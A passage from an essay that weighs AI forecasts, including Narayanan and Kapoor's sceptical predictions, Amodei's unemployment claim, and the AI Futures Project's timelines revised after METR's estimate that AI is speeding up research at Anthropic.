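Narayanan and Kapoor say that detailed scenarios with dates make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence, so they would probably object to any threshold. But a claim that adoption is slow can be tested only if some level of adoption would contradict it. In surveys of American workers by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the share of working hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. A straight line through those two figures reaches about 16% in August 2030, so a threshold of 25% allows for considerable acceleration. A share above 25% would mean that adoption was much faster than the essay implies, even if the effects on output were still small.

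Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Neither prediction has a date or a threshold for "meaningfully". Persuasion experiments usually measure changes in opinions or donations, which aren't clearly against anyone's interests, so even a large win for AI could leave the persuasion prediction unresolved.

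Amodei said that unemployment "could" reach 10–20%, and Mullins would have discarded the forecast because of that word. To be scored, it needs a probability from him as well as a date. It also needs a way to distinguish the effect of AI from that of an ordinary recession. American unemployment has reached 10% only twice since 1983, in October 2009 and for four months in 2020, and AI caused neither. The comparison between occupations helps because recessions usually hit builders and factory workers harder than people who work at screens, but it wouldn't prove that AI was the cause.

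### When AI does the research

The records in the earlier sections all come from a time when people did the research. If AI does the research, each improvement in AI will speed up the next, and any curve fitted to past progress will be too low. Kurzweil made a similar argument about technology in general, and his forecasts for cheap computers and longer lifespans were far too early. However, he assumed the acceleration, while the AI Futures Project has a measurement of it.

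The measurement comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese article about the new forecasts. METR combined many test results into one score and estimated that the score of Anthropic's models had risen by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed.

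Lifland and colleagues used this to estimate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They took 80% of the extra speed of 0.9, which is about 0.7. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% in the most aggressive version of their model.

The estimate rests on thin evidence. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the overall acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1, AI would account for a speed-up of only 8%. METR called the 80% figure a guess, and the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, and AI improves fastest on tasks like these. The record covers one company and includes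 only about a year of the faster growth.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate dates from the speed-up, and nearly all the results fall between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because most of them use figures from Anthropic or METR's study of Anthropic. If those figures are misleading, the methods that use them will be wrong together, as Coates's forecasts were when they relied on the same belief about world government.

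Their dates have also moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the dates only slightly, but they admitted to "huge weaknesses" in their earlier method, which depended on the length of the programming tasks AI could complete. They preferred to track how much AI speeds up programmers. In November, the METR study moved the dates again. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, and these did so publicly, but anyone who had planned around the February forecast would have had to revise those plans by November.

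Narayanan doubts that every step from automating tasks to runaway progress will hold, and he cites programming as a precedent. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and Narayanan accepts that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. People had expected this milestone to cause an explosion of new software and make programmers obsolete, but it did neither. Teams release software moderately faster, and it remains unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same in research, where people will keep the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down.

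His precedent is useful, but it covers only about a year, and programming inside an AI company may differ from programming at a bank. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the limits on its power lie outside the technology. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement causes a break with the past. That is reasonable, though it means his forecast no longer covers the event the two sides most disagree about.

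Other sceptics accept part of the case. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that runaway self-improvement is not imminent. He has a good record on solar prices, whose fall he foresaw in 2011. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that people worried about AI safety should spend so much time on the question. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is much readier to accept the believers' claims about AI's direction than their claims about its speed and scale. The older record supports treating the two differently, since Naisbitt, Kaku and Dixon were all better on direction than on dates.

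These forecasts also differ from most of the older ones because some of the people making them can help bring them about, as NASA could. Amodei and Clark both help run an AI company, and Clark acknowledges that he both describes events in AI and helps cause them. Their position makes their claims about what models will do more credible, but it gives them no special insight into hospitals or labour markets, and they have products to sell.

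The AI Futures Project's past errors give a rough correction to its new forecast. It published that forecast about 14 months before the end of 2027, when it expects a superhuman researcher. If progress again runs at 65–75% of the pace it expects, the researcher would arrive in the summer of 2028. That delay is far shorter than Kurzweil's 14-year error on talking assistants. But the correction assumes that AI research needs only more of what has worked since 2025. If it needs a new idea, the delay could be of any length.
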